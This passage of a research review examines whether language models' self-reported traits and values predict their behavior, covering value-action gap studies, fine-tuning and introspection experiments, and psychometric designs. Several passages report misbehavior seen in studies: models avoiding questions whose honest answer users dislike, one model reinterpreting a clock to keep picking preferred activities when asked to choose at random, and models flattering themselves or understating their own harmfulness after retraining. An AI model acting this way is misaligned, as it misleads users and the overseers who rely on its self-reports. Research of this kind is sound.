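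This is the best evidence that self-reports can carry information about behavior, but it is limited because the successful questions ask directly about the behavior they predict. A broad value dimension is much closer to a Big Five trait than to a stated plan for a card game. As in the earlier study, assigning a persona made self-reports more consistent across conversations but did not make behavior match them.

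### Could dispositions be hidden behind the weak links?

The dimensions could still reflect dispositions if these tests were poor. The behavioral measures may have been bad, the models too alike, or the questions and tasks about different situations. Whether this objection holds depends on the study, because the four teams measured quite different things.

| Study | Self-report | Behavior | What varied |
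|---|---|---|---|
| Contreras | Typical chatbot behavior | Rated chat replies | 25 models |
| *The Personality Illusion* | Broad human traits | Tasks with short answers | Runs of 12 models, personas |
| Taubenfeld and colleagues | Statements about advice | Recommendations in dilemmas | 25 models, statements within a model |
| Kocielnik and colleagues | Intentions for one task | Tasks with short answers | Runs of 11 models, personas |

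Unreliable behavioral measures are a good explanation for the sycophancy results. If a model's sycophancy under one setting doesn't predict its sycophancy under the same setting in a new conversation, no questionnaire could predict it either. But this means the differences between those runs were not lasting tendencies. The explanation works less well for Contreras, since correcting for noise changed little, and least well for Taubenfeld and colleagues, whose models nearly always repeated their advice.

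In some cases, the models may well have been too similar to show a correlation. Every model in Contreras's study scored between 1.01 and 1.98 on Deference, and the shared recommendations in the advice study also suggest that the models were similar. But similarity can't explain the result for Guardedness, because self-report scores ranged from 2.77 to 4.67 and both people and judges saw clear differences in behavior.

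Mismatched situations are the most plausible explanation for the weak links between broad traits and behavior in card games, and they may have contributed to the result for Guardedness. They don't explain the advice study well, because models there rated statements about the advice they give and then gave advice in dilemmas based on those statements. Reviewers had confirmed that the statements and dilemmas matched, but the ratings still predicted the advice poorly. The study's rule that a model must choose one action is somewhat artificial, because models often recommend both without it.

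The reply therefore weakens the case against dispositions but provides little evidence for them. None of the four teams found a broad self-reported dimension that reliably predicted how models differed in behavior. This could be because such scores come from response habits or word meaning, or because models have real dispositions but describe them badly.

All four studies measured personality traits or styles of answering, not values. Self-reported values could predict behavior better or worse than these do. Values such as fairness concern which outcome to prefer, so a choice between two outcomes might reveal them more directly than a rating of tone or caution. But values are also more obviously admirable than verbosity, so models may be more likely to claim them regardless of how they behave.

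## Whether stated values predict choices, and how large a link to expect

Contreras and others found that models' self-reported traits hardly predicted their behavior. Several teams have also compared models' stated values with their choices. Their results range from no agreement to almost perfect agreement, and much of that range comes from how the researchers asked the questions and scored the answers.

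### Stated values and chosen actions

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as health and religion, to make 132 scenarios. For each scenario and each of 56 values from Schwartz's theory, a language model wrote one action that expresses the value and one that goes against it, 14,784 actions in all. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, then stated whether they agreed with a value in a given scenario and, in a separate task, chose between the two actions.

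Models' statements and choices conflicted in 14 to 19% of the 7,392 cases, but the two would often match by chance, because models endorse most values and mostly choose actions that express them. Shen and colleagues therefore used F1, with rejection of a value as the class to detect. GPT-4o mini scored highest, at .56, and GPT-3.5 Turbo lowest, at .18, compared with about .30 for random answers.

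GPT-3.5 Turbo's low score reflects a general tendency to choose the action that expresses a value, more than its treatment of particular values. In 1,385 of its 1,421 mismatches, it rejected a value and then chose the action that expresses it. Its F1 score implies that it chose the opposing action only about 190 times in all, so its choices carried little information about which values it had rejected.

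The actions also resemble questionnaire items. The action for social power in a health scenario, for example, is a first-person statement about choosing the family's health care provider and making sure everyone complies. Picking that statement is similar to agreeing with one of the portraits in Schwartz's questionnaire, so the study partly compares two kinds of self-description.

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) used free-form advice instead. The study gave GPT-4o 4,941 dilemmas and three other models about 500 of them. For each dilemma, the models stated whether they would encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of Schwartz's ten values, and separately wrote advice to the user. A model judge identified the values in the advice. Agreement between the stated values and those in the advice (F1) was between .44 and .48, compared with about .30 by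 chance. Step-by-step reasoning before answering lowered agreement in three of the four models.

However, this scoring treats a value as neutral if the advice never mentions it. If a model would encourage six values and writes a short reply that mentions only two of them, it gets four mismatches, even though nothing in the reply goes against the other four.

### When models choose almost alike

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, built 15,000 four-option questions from 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 wrote the options, each an action expressing one of Schwartz's ten values. Ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, answered the questions, as did 47 people, who saw about 110 each. The models and the people also completed the 40-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire.

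The researchers counted how often each model and each person chose each of ten values. The models were very similar, with the ten frequencies correlating at .99 or higher for every pair. For pairs of people, the correlations ranged from −.79 to .98. Some of the variation among people is noise, since they answered far fewer questions than the models and gave the same answer to a repeated question only 69% of the time.

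The average person's choices also correlated with the average model's at .99, perhaps because some options were better advice than others. For example, an option written to express power may be a poor way to settle a family quarrel, and most respondents would avoid it whatever they value.

Two models whose choices correlate at .99 can still differ in how often they choose a particular value, and a questionnaire could predict that difference. If every model made exactly the same choices, there would be no difference to predict. Suppose Model A chooses benevolence 24% of the time, security 14% and power 4%, while Model B chooses them 20%, 14% and 6% of the time. Their profiles correlate above .99, even with the four-point difference in benevolence.

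Such small differences are hard to measure, though. Suppose models choose benevolence 22% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between models. If each model answers 100 randomly drawn questions, chance alone will typically move its rate by about 4 points. Even perfect self-reports would then correlate with the observed rates at only about .43. With 15,000 questions per model, that correlation would rise to .99.

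Zhang and colleagues found a similar lack of variety in survey answers, but models differ more on some choices. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, estimated models' attitudes to risk from the scores the models assign to the options on a menu, and the estimates varied almost fourfold between model families. To check their method, they trained an open model to have a known level of risk aversion, which the method recovered. Choices on which models differ this much are a fairer test of whether self-reports predict behavior.

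### A fair standard

Few people act consistently on the values they profess, so we should not require models to. Huang, Qin and colleagues report that questionnaire scores correlated with choices at .32 for models and .41 for people. Each correlation compares average profiles over only ten values, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from about −.4 to .8 for models and from −.3 to .8 for people. The study therefore does not show that models are less consistent than people.

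These figures also don't show whether respondents who score higher on benevolence choose benevolent actions more often than others do, which a value dimension should predict. Correlations across people depend heavily on what researchers measure. Schwartz found a correlation of .48 between tradition and religiosity, which are both broad and fairly stable. Song and colleagues found a partial correlation of .06 between people's values and their reactions to single replies.

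Models should show weaker correlations than people if they differ less in their values. Suppose a value correlates with some behavior at *r* across people, and the spread of models' values is *u* times the human spread. If the value affects behavior equally strongly in both groups, and everything else that affects it varies equally, the correlation across models is

*r*<sub>models</sub> = *ur* / √(1 − *r*² + *u*²*r*²)

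If stated values and choices correlate at .40 in people, the expected correlation is .21 among models whose stated values vary half as much as people's, and .11 among models whose stated values vary a quarter as much. These figures would be higher if models also vary less than people in the other influences on their behavior.

A study would need about 170 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .21. Contreras used 25, and with that many models a correlation must reach about .40 to be statistically significant. A study of that size could easily miss a link as strong as the one found in humans.

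### How the method changes the gap

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) showed in *Mind the Gap* that the answer options alone can make the same model look consistent or inconsistent. They had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in pairs and then choose between two actions in 3,000 dilemmas. One version required the models to pick a side, while another also let them answer that the two were equal or that it depends. The researchers ranked the values by how often each one won in the comparisons and in the dilemmas, leaving out neutral answers, and correlated the two rankings.

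When models had to pick a side both in stating their values and in resolving dilemmas, agreement between their values and choices varied widely. Agreement rose when they could answer neutrally about their values but not in the dilemmas. For the largest version of Llama 3.1, the correlation rose from about .2 to about .7. When neutral answers were allowed in both tasks, the correlation was around zero or below for many models.

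For example, suppose a model firmly ranks honesty above creativity and care above privacy, but has no clear preference in the other four pairs. If it must choose in those too, it might happen to rank care above honesty, privacy above honesty, care above creativity, and creativity above privacy. Care then wins all three of its comparisons, and the other values win one each.

If the model can give neutral answers, only the two firm comparisons count. Honesty and care each win one, and privacy and creativity each lose one. Suppose that forced choices in the dilemmas rank honesty first, then care, privacy and creativity. With neutral answers allowed, the model picks a side in only two unusual dilemmas, and privacy beats care in one and creativity beats honesty in the other. The table shows the ranks, where tied values share an average rank.

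| | Stated, forced | Stated, neutral allowed | Dilemmas, forced | Dilemmas, neutral allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Care | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Privacy | 3 | 3.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 1.5 |

The correlation between a model's value rankings in its statements and in its dilemma choices changes with the answer format, even though the model's values stay the same. When both tasks force an answer, the correlation is .26. Allowing neutral answers when the model states its values raises it to .89, because the arbitrary answers drop out. Allowing them in the dilemmas too changes it to −1, because of two unusual cases.

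The .89 applies only to comparisons on which the model has a firm view, and the −1 hardly describes the model. In the real data, 48% to 100% of the stated comparisons were neutral, depending on the model. Mahajan and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure neutral answers instead of discarding them. Their results also suggest that many models don't have a complete ranking of these values. Giving models their own stated ranking as an instruction did not reliably make their choices match it, and it made the Claude models less consistent.

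The wording of the questions can also create a gap. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared models' answers to 23 general questions with their choices in specific situations. The probability of following a principle changed by an average of .37 for GPT-4.1 and .36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. But one general question is about whether people put looks above money when choosing a partner, while in the matching situation the model has to choose a partner itself. A model could answer that most people put looks first and still choose the richer partner without contradicting itself.

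Some mismatches between stated values and choices may come from decision errors rather than different values. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a statistical model that estimates preferences and decision errors together. This model predicted new choices better than versions that estimated only one of them, so both seem to affect choices.

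### Narrow preferences that do predict choices

Links are much stronger when researchers ask about specific things instead of broad values. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute asked five unnamed frontier models which of 72 possible donation recipients they preferred. In separate queries, the models advised a user where to donate. The rankings from the models' stated preferences and from their advice correlated at .94 to .98. Models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they ranked lower (correlations of .57 to .83).

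The donation result is limited evidence that stated preferences predict behavior, because "which do you prefer?" and "which should I give to?" are nearly the same question. The preferences had little effect on behavior that was less similar to stating a preference. When a correct answer to a reading question would earn money for a recipient, accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between the most and least preferred recipients, and not always in the expected direction. On longer tasks that required tools, Slama and colleagues found no effect, though they tested too few cases to detect a small one.

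Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested effort more thoroughly. Seven models chose between outcomes such as saving lives in different countries, and their choices were coherent enough to predict new ones with 94% accuracy. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if they won. Work for a preferred outcome beat work for a less preferred one in 51.2% of the decided comparisons, no better than chance. Urging the models to do well produced the better version 76.8% of the time.

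The cause did make a difference when it was plainly harmful, as work that would benefit such a cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with work that had no sponsor. An assistant trained to do its best for every user might work equally hard for any acceptable cause, even if it had real preferences among them. The result therefore limits what the preferences can be said to affect, but does not show that they aren't real.

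*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of a stated preference affecting an unrelated choice. Models rated 100 weekend activities from 0 to 100. In a new conversation, a user named two of the activities and asked the model to pick one completely at random, ignoring any preferences. GPT-5.5's ratings correlated at .82 with how often it picked each activity. Access to a clock, which it could have used to choose randomly, only reduced the correlation to .53. The model often decided how to interpret the time after seeing it, which let it keep picking the activities it preferred. A coin-flipping tool reduced the correlation to .14.

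This comes close to what a disposition requires, since the user had asked for a choice that preferences did not affect. The preference ratings might partly reflect what the model would rate as good for the user. When Betley and colleagues asked about that separately, the preference ratings usually explained the picks better, but the two sets of ratings were too similar to establish which mattered. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no such bias when they reasoned at greatest length. In an exploratory experiment, models did put more effort into a money transfer when they favored the recipient, so whether preferences affect effort remains open.

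All these correlations are across recipients or activities within one model. They show that a model's ratings can help predict its choices, but not that a difference between two models' benevolence scores predicts a difference in their choices.

### Choosing tasks and then doing them

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that models have consistent preferences of their own. It tested 20 models from ten providers, and the models had to carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, a model picked between two versions of a task, one twice as long as the other. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors. When tedious and creative tasks were the same length, models chose the shorter version more often for the tedious ones. A general preference for writing less can't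 explain this difference, which was larger in more capable models.

In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. The researchers turned the choices into Elo ratings, a chess system in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. The most and least popular types of question were usually more than 600 points apart, enough for a model to choose the more popular type 97% of the time. All 20 models avoided questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear. On average, this trait lowered a question's rating by 310 points, which would cut the chance of a model choosing it over an otherwise similar question from 50% to about 14%.

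The questions the models most preferred were designed to produce the kind of text they write when free to write anything. Wang and colleagues call this a preference for leisure. However, a language model wrote those questions, while real users wrote most of the others. The models also preferred well-written questions in general, so they may have preferred these partly because they were better written.

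More capable models were also less likely to contradict themselves by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Together with the tedium results, this makes it unlikely that the choices are just noise or a habit of picking the first option. The researchers also adjusted for that habit when calculating the ratings. Models seem to have some lasting tendencies in what they choose.

It is much less clear that value dimensions measure those tendencies. Wang and colleagues do not compare the choices with self-reported values in their main results. Avoiding tedium might be related to Schwartz's stimulation value. If so, models with higher stimulation scores should avoid tedious tasks more. Avoiding unwelcome truths might be related to honesty, but a model can value honesty and still prefer an easier question.

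The models agreed less about workplace tasks than about questions. Their rankings of nine industries typically correlated at .5 to .6, compared with .79 for their rankings of question types. The workplace choices therefore leave more differences between models for a self-report to predict than the Reddit dilemmas did.

### Values in real conversations

Researchers can also look for values in what models do in ordinary use. At Anthropic, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, sampled 700,000 conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for subjective judgment. Another Claude model read each conversation and named the values that seemed to guide the assistant's replies, finding 3,307 different values in all. Human reviewers judged that the extracted values accurately represented the conversations 98.8% of the time.

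Observing values in real conversations avoids questionnaires and invented dilemmas, but the values Claude expresses depend heavily on the user and the task. Helpfulness, the most common value, appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, whereas healthy boundaries came up mainly in relationship advice. When Claude supported a user who had expressed a value, it expressed the same value in about 20% of cases. Even for transparency, the steadiest value across tasks, the standard deviation of its frequency was 1.23 times the average. A disposition need not appear in every task, since few requests for marketing copy involve healthy boundaries. But raw frequencies can't separate Claude's own leanings from what users ask for.

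Huang, Durmus and colleagues drew their 3,307 values from behavior but grouped them by word meaning. They computed an embedding for each value's name and grouped the embeddings with k-means, as in ValueLex. They then edited the groups' names and descriptions by hand. The five broad categories are practical, epistemic (concerned with knowledge), social, protective and personal. "Patient wellbeing" and "child safety" can end up together because the phrases have related meanings, even if the two values never appear in the same conversation.

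## Study designs that could separate the explanations

Most studies so far measured models as they were and looked for correlations, which dispositions, word meaning and response habits can all produce. A stronger study would create a situation in which the three explanations predict different results. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) criticizes a common design that fails to do this, which compares models' average personality scores with people's. Human averages on a five-point scale are close to the midpoint (2.89 to 3.66 in one sample). If a questionnaire has equal numbers of forward- and reverse-keyed items, a model that answers 4 to every item scores 3, which also looks like a human average.

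### Training a new tendency and asking about it

A valid measure has to respond when the thing it measures changes, a requirement that Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, takes from Borsboom and colleagues. Researchers can test whether self-reports meet it by fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on new examples. They could use thousands of evenly divided budgets that never mention fairness, then ask the model how much it values fairness. If self-reports follow dispositions, the fairness rating should rise. If ratings come only from a response habit, the fairness rating should not rise more than the others. Word meaning alone gives no reason for the rating to change, but it does predict that if the fairness rating rises, the justice rating will too.

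Betley, Bao and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). They fine-tuned models on examples of a behavior, such as choosing risky gambles, without describing it. The models could then name the behavior. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that answers "Risk-seeking" when asked about its predisposition in choosing between lotteries. Models trained to avoid risk reported being risk-averse, and models trained to write insecure code said their code was insecure.

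Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the experiment with open Gemma and Qwen models and also tried a game in which the model has to get the other player to say a secret word. The table shows how often the models' self-descriptions matched their training after a very small adjustment to one layer or a larger one to all layers.

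| Trained behavior | Small adjustment | Larger adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing risky gambles | 100% | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | 85% | 82% |
| Getting a player to say "ring" | 66% | 72% |
| Getting a player to say "spring" | 56% | 68% |

Some of the questions hinted strongly at the answer. One told the model it had been trained to choose between lotteries in a particular way and asked which way. Bozoukov and colleagues report no rates for the untrained models, but when they applied the adjustment for risky choices to questions about code, or the reverse, only 10 to 22% of the answers matched, so the models were probably not just guessing. Adding one fixed list of numbers to a model's internal activity had nearly the same effect as fine-tuning. This suggests that training on risky choices may simply make the idea of risk more prominent in the model, which then affects both its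 choices and its self-descriptions.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, made guessing much harder by using random preferences. They invented 100 decisions for different characters, such as Macbeth choosing a condo, and gave each character random weights for five features, such as ceiling height. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices per character without showing them the weights. Afterwards, the models' reported weights correlated at .54 and .50 with the weights behind their choices. The original models' reports correlated with the same weights at only .10 and −.01, so common sense can't explain the result.

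The models could also report weights that nobody had trained into them, with correlations of .46 and .40. This finding is closer to the question about value dimensions, but it is weaker evidence because common sense could produce much of it. For example, the common knowledge that people like light and quiet could shape both a model's choices and its descriptions of them. Plunkett and colleagues add that fine-tuning on choices might make models tend to give matching reports without enabling them to introspect. This would not matter for a questionnaire, provided the reports stayed accurate.

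### Whether a model knows more about itself than others do

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model predicts its own behavior better than another model does. They trained Llama 3.1 70B to answer questions about its own hypothetical replies, such as whether it would give an even number or choose a wealth-seeking option. They then trained GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama. On new tasks, Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o was correct about itself 49.4% of the time and Llama was correct about GPT-4o 36.6% of the time, so the advantage does not come from one model being more capable.

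The researchers next changed GPT-4o's behavior by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Where its behavior had changed, its predictions about itself matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time. Nobody had trained it to predict the new behavior, so this is good evidence that its self-descriptions partly followed the change.

However, before any training in self-prediction, the models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. They also failed to predict features of longer replies, such as the sentiment of a movie review. In the test closest to measuring a disposition, models predicted whether they would change an answer when a user asked if they were sure. Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, but GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 76.5% of the time, so Llama showed no special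 knowledge of its own sycophancy.

A model asked about a short reply it would give might work out the reply internally and then report a feature of it. It can't do that for thousands of situations at once, which is roughly what a question about how much it values fairness would require. Accurate answers about single replies are therefore limited evidence that a model can accurately report its general values.

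Other results are mixed. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) concludes that leading models do have privileged access to their own behavior, though success on one task does not guarantee success on another. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) warns that a model may predict itself better than another model does only because the two were trained differently. In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models of three sizes to have hidden habits, then asked them general questions about unusual behavior. Without special training in self-description, models of every size named the habit less than 10% of the time. Fine-tuned models may therefore need to be asked about the right subject before they can report what they learned.

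### Self-descriptions that change more than behavior

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested a broader change. Training a model on wrong answers to trivia questions can make it harmful in unrelated conversations. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers, then retrained them on correct ones. At each stage, the models rated their own harmfulness, and a judge model scored their replies to 320 provocative prompts.

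| Average on a scale from 0 to 1 | After wrong answers | After correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of replies | .71 | .43 |
| Self-rated harmfulness | .62 | .14 |

Both times, self-ratings moved in the direction the disposition account predicts. But after retraining, the models described themselves as nearly harmless while their replies were still often harmful, so the self-ratings greatly overstated the recovery.

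The study also included the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which covers values such as care, equality and loyalty. Its scores shifted as expected after training on trivia. After similar training on insecure code, they sometimes moved in the opposite direction from the models' direct assessments of the same values. The questionnaire was therefore less reliable than direct questions for measuring the change.

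These fine-tuning experiments are the strongest evidence that a model's self-descriptions can reflect its dispositions, but they do not establish that the value dimensions extracted from ordinary models reflect dispositions too. The researchers used many consistent examples to train strong tendencies into the models, whereas two commercial models may differ only slightly in how much they favor fairness. The experiments also test whether ratings change with training, not why ratings of different values vary together. If training a model to divide budgets evenly raises its ratings of both fairness and justice, the justice rating may have risen only because the two words have similar meanings.

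A test of structure would measure two behaviors that a dimension, such as justice, is supposed to connect. Researchers could train a model to divide budgets evenly, then check whether it also applies the same rules to everyone when it grades essays. They would also have the model rate itself on both behaviors. If both behaviors change along with both self-ratings, the justice dimension describes a tendency in the model. If both self-ratings rise but only the budgeting changes, word meaning has connected the ratings of two separate behaviors.

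### Inducing values with a prompt

Telling a model what to value is easier, but then the instruction contains the answer. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) told seven models to imagine being a person with one of Schwartz's ten values, and defined the value in the prompt. For example, they defined power as status, prestige and control over people and resources. The models then answered Schwartz's 40-item questionnaire. The resulting maps of values closely resembled the human one. Each model's average similarity was between .74 and .87, where 1 is a perfect match.

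The researchers also compared the links between values and behavior in the models with those in people, and the two patterns correlated at .39 to .78 on average, depending on the measure. But most of the behavior measures were self-reports. The models rated how likely they were to donate to various causes, how helpful they were, and how often they had done certain things in the past year. They also filled in a personality inventory. The only other measure was a hypothetical game about keeping money or giving it away.

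All three explanations are compatible with this success. For instance, the definition of universalism mentions protecting the environment, and one of the donation questions is about environmental organizations, so a model could connect the two through word meaning alone. When the prompts named a value without defining it, the expected oppositions between values appeared only in part, so the definitions probably supplied some of the structure.

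The reported significance levels also overstate the evidence. Yehudai and colleagues drew 100 random resamples of their data, computed the match with people in each, and tested whether the average differed from zero. Drawing more resamples would make almost any match look significant without adding information. The study does achieve its main aim of showing that models can convincingly portray people with given values. To test dispositions, researchers would have to follow the prompt with tasks that don't mention the value. *The Personality Illusion* did this and found that personas changed self-reports far more than behavior.

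### Removing similarity of meaning

Researchers can also estimate how much of a correlation table word meaning explains, then examine the rest. For each pair of items *j* and *k*, they would fit

*r*<sub>jk</sub> = *a* + *b* · *s*<sub>jk</sub> + *d*<sub>jk</sub>

Here *r*<sub>jk</sub> is the correlation between models' answers to the two items, *s*<sub>jk</sub> is the similarity of the items' texts, and *d*<sub>jk</sub> is what remains. The constants *a* and *b* are the same for every pair of items.

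If word meaning is the only source of structure, the remainders should be noise and should not replicate in a new group of models. If dispositions contribute, some remainders should replicate, because models may differ more in one tendency than in another. Remainders caused by response habits would also replicate, but they would depend on which items are reverse-keyed.

Suppose that fairness and justice have a similarity of .9, as do boldness and adventure, and that every other pair has a similarity of .1. The answers correlate at .8 for fairness and justice, .3 for boldness and adventure, and .1 for the other pairs. The best-fitting line predicts .55 for both similar pairs, leaving residuals of +.25 for fairness and justice and −.25 for boldness and adventure. Word meaning can't explain this difference, but the difference would arise if models varied more in how fairly they behave than in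 how boldly.

Adjusting for similarity of meaning can also remove evidence of dispositions. If boldness and adventure also correlated at .8, as in the original four-word table, the line would fit perfectly and nothing would remain, even though accurate reports of real dispositions could have produced the same table. The adjustment for wording in *COMPASS 2.0* has the same limitation.

The adjustment can also remove too little. Text embeddings measure meaning imperfectly, and whatever they miss stays in the remainders. Since words mean much the same to every model, this leftover meaning would replicate across models and could be mistaken for a disposition. Researchers should therefore use several embedding models as well as human judgments of similarity, and check whether the remaining pattern also appears in behavior.

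Even real remainders would replicate only roughly in small samples. With 25 models, chance typically shifts a correlation near zero by about .20. If the true remainders typically differ from zero by .15, those from two separate groups of that size would correlate at only about .35. Nobody appears to have run this test on ValueLex or GPLA. Rewriting items, as Song and colleagues did, avoids the statistical adjustment but requires new wording that still measures the same value.

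### Measuring two values in three ways

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table, called a multitrait-multimethod table. Suppose researchers measure fairness and daring in a large group of models by three methods:

- **Rating.** The model rates how important the value is to it.
- **Advice.** A judge model scores how strongly the model's advice supports the value.
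- **Action.** A program records how evenly the model divides budgets and how often it picks the riskier of two plans.

Here is an invented set of results.

| | Fairness, rating | Daring, rating | Fairness, advice | Daring, advice | Fairness, action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daring, rating | .35 | | | | |
| Fairness, advice | .50 | .10 | | | |
| Daring, advice | .10 | .45 | .20 | | |
| Fairness, action | .10 | .05 | .15 | .05 | |
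| Daring, action | .05 | .40 | .05 | .45 | .05 |

Campbell and Fiske's main requirement is that different measures of the same value correlate clearly above zero and more strongly than measures of different values do, even when those measures share a method. Daring meets this standard because its three measures correlate at .40 to .45, while no correlation between daring and fairness exceeds .35.

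Self-ratings of fairness correlate at .50 with the fairness of the models' advice, but neither predicts how evenly the models divide budgets (.10 and .15). With only ratings and advice, the fairness measure would have looked valid. Word meaning could explain this result if the judge scores advice by how closely its wording resembles "fairness" and the models rate themselves by the same associations. If dispositions explained everything, fairness ratings and advice would predict behavior, as they do for daring. The correlation of .35 between self-ratings of fairness and daring probably reflects a response habit, since the two are almost unrelated in what the models do.

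*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applies these criteria to models playing 75 characters, covering six narrow traits and three methods. Different measures of the same trait correlated at .73 on average. The correlation was significantly above zero in 99% of 360 tests, but only 68% met all the criteria. In two further datasets, creative imagination and intellectual curiosity, which are close in meaning, were the hardest traits to tell apart from the others. However, the respondents were characters, not different models.

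*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) found that two ways of scoring text for the same traits correlated at only .06 on average. Correlations between different traits were similarly low, but this is not evidence that the methods distinguish the traits, because their scores barely agreed even for the same trait.

Contreras compared the five dimensions of the chatbot questionnaire with Big Five scores from the same 25 models. Both measures are questionnaires, so response habits could affect both. Ratings of chat replies by people and by model judges are better second and third methods. These two sets of ratings agreed with each other, but self-report matched neither, the same pattern as for fairness in the invented table.

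### Predicting new behavior from a score fixed in advance

Researchers could also preregister a scoring rule and a behavioral test, publishing both before collecting any data so that they can't choose whichever items or tasks happen to give a good result. They would then compare the dimension's predictions with simpler predictions.

Suppose a model rates fairness 6, justice 5, boldness 2 and adventure 3, and the new task is to divide a bonus among employees. The similarity between the task description and the four words is .6, .5, .1 and .1. The same answers yield three predictors:

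| Predictor | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Value dimension | Average of fairness and justice | 5.5 |
| Text similarity | All four ratings, weighted by similarity to the task | 5.1 |
| Response habit | Plain average of all four ratings | 4.0 |

Researchers would compute the three scores for every model and see which best predicts how evenly the models divide the bonus. If the dimension reflects a disposition, its score should predict best. If it only groups words by meaning, the text-weighted score should predict just as well. If the ratings mainly reflect a response habit, neither of those scores should predict better than the plain average, which would probably predict little.

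The dimension and the text-weighted score are so similar here that a single task could hardly separate them. Researchers would need tasks that the dimension should predict but whose descriptions share little meaning with its items. They should also compare the dimension's predictions with predictions made from the text alone, without any model's ratings. Text-only predictions can't rank models, because the text is the same for all of them, but they can show which situations are likely to bring out more of a behavior in models generally.

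*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) comes closest to this design. It covers nine behavioral tests, including sycophancy, lying under pressure and misusing tools, and 12 model versions from six companies, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model estimated how often it would show a behavior in various situations, such as abandoning a correct answer in different school subjects. The researchers fixed their main claims in advance and tested those claims on situations they had set aside.

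| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| Self-report from a general description | .04 |
| The same question about AI agents in general | .16 |
| Self-prediction after seeing the exact test questions | .24 |
| The same question about AI agents in general | .28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves | .35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | .53 |

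Self-reports therefore predicted behavior less well than answers that did not concern the model. Blandfort and Pawar left out cases with too little reliable variation, so the behavior was not simply too noisy to predict. The models also differed from one another. On some of the tests, most of the reliable variation between situations was specific to the model, although on a test of knowledge only about 4% was.

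What the models added when answering about themselves was mainly flattering. For behaviors where a high rate is harmful, they estimated their own rates 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general. After the researchers adjusted for how other models behaved, self-prediction with the exact questions still added a little (.12), but the plain self-report did not clearly add anything (.04, interval −.06 to .14).

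In the development data, models seemed to predict their own behavior better than other models could on two of the tests, but this advantage disappeared in the data set aside for the final analysis. Fine-tuning models on records of their own behavior improved some predictions, but it also changed the behavior, so a model could end up describing how it used to act.

Blandfort and Pawar asked about rates of behavior, not values, and did not test whether self-reports predict differences between models. A study that did test this would still benefit from their comparison with other models' answers, which shows how much of a prediction any assistant could have made.

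Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, show why a text-only comparison is needed. Earlier researchers had sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's internal activity. The model could learn to predict the groups, which they took as a sign of introspection. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers given only the input text did as well or better. When they made the groups unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell close to that of always guessing the larger group.

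### How many models a study needs

Small samples make most of these designs unreliable. With *n* independent models, a correlation reaches the 5% significance level when it exceeds

*t* / √(*t*² + *n* − 2)

With 25 models, as in Contreras's sample, the critical *t* is 2.07, so a correlation must reach 2.07 / √(4.28 + 23), or about .40, to be significant. If the true correlation is .30, a study of that size has about a 31% chance of finding a significant result. Any significant positive correlation it finds will be an overestimate, because it must be at least about .40.

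The number of models needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation *r* is approximately

*n* = 3 + (2.80 / *z*)², where *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*))

For a correlation of .30, *z* is .31 and *n* is about 85. For a correlation of .20, *n* rises to about 194, and for .10, to about 783.

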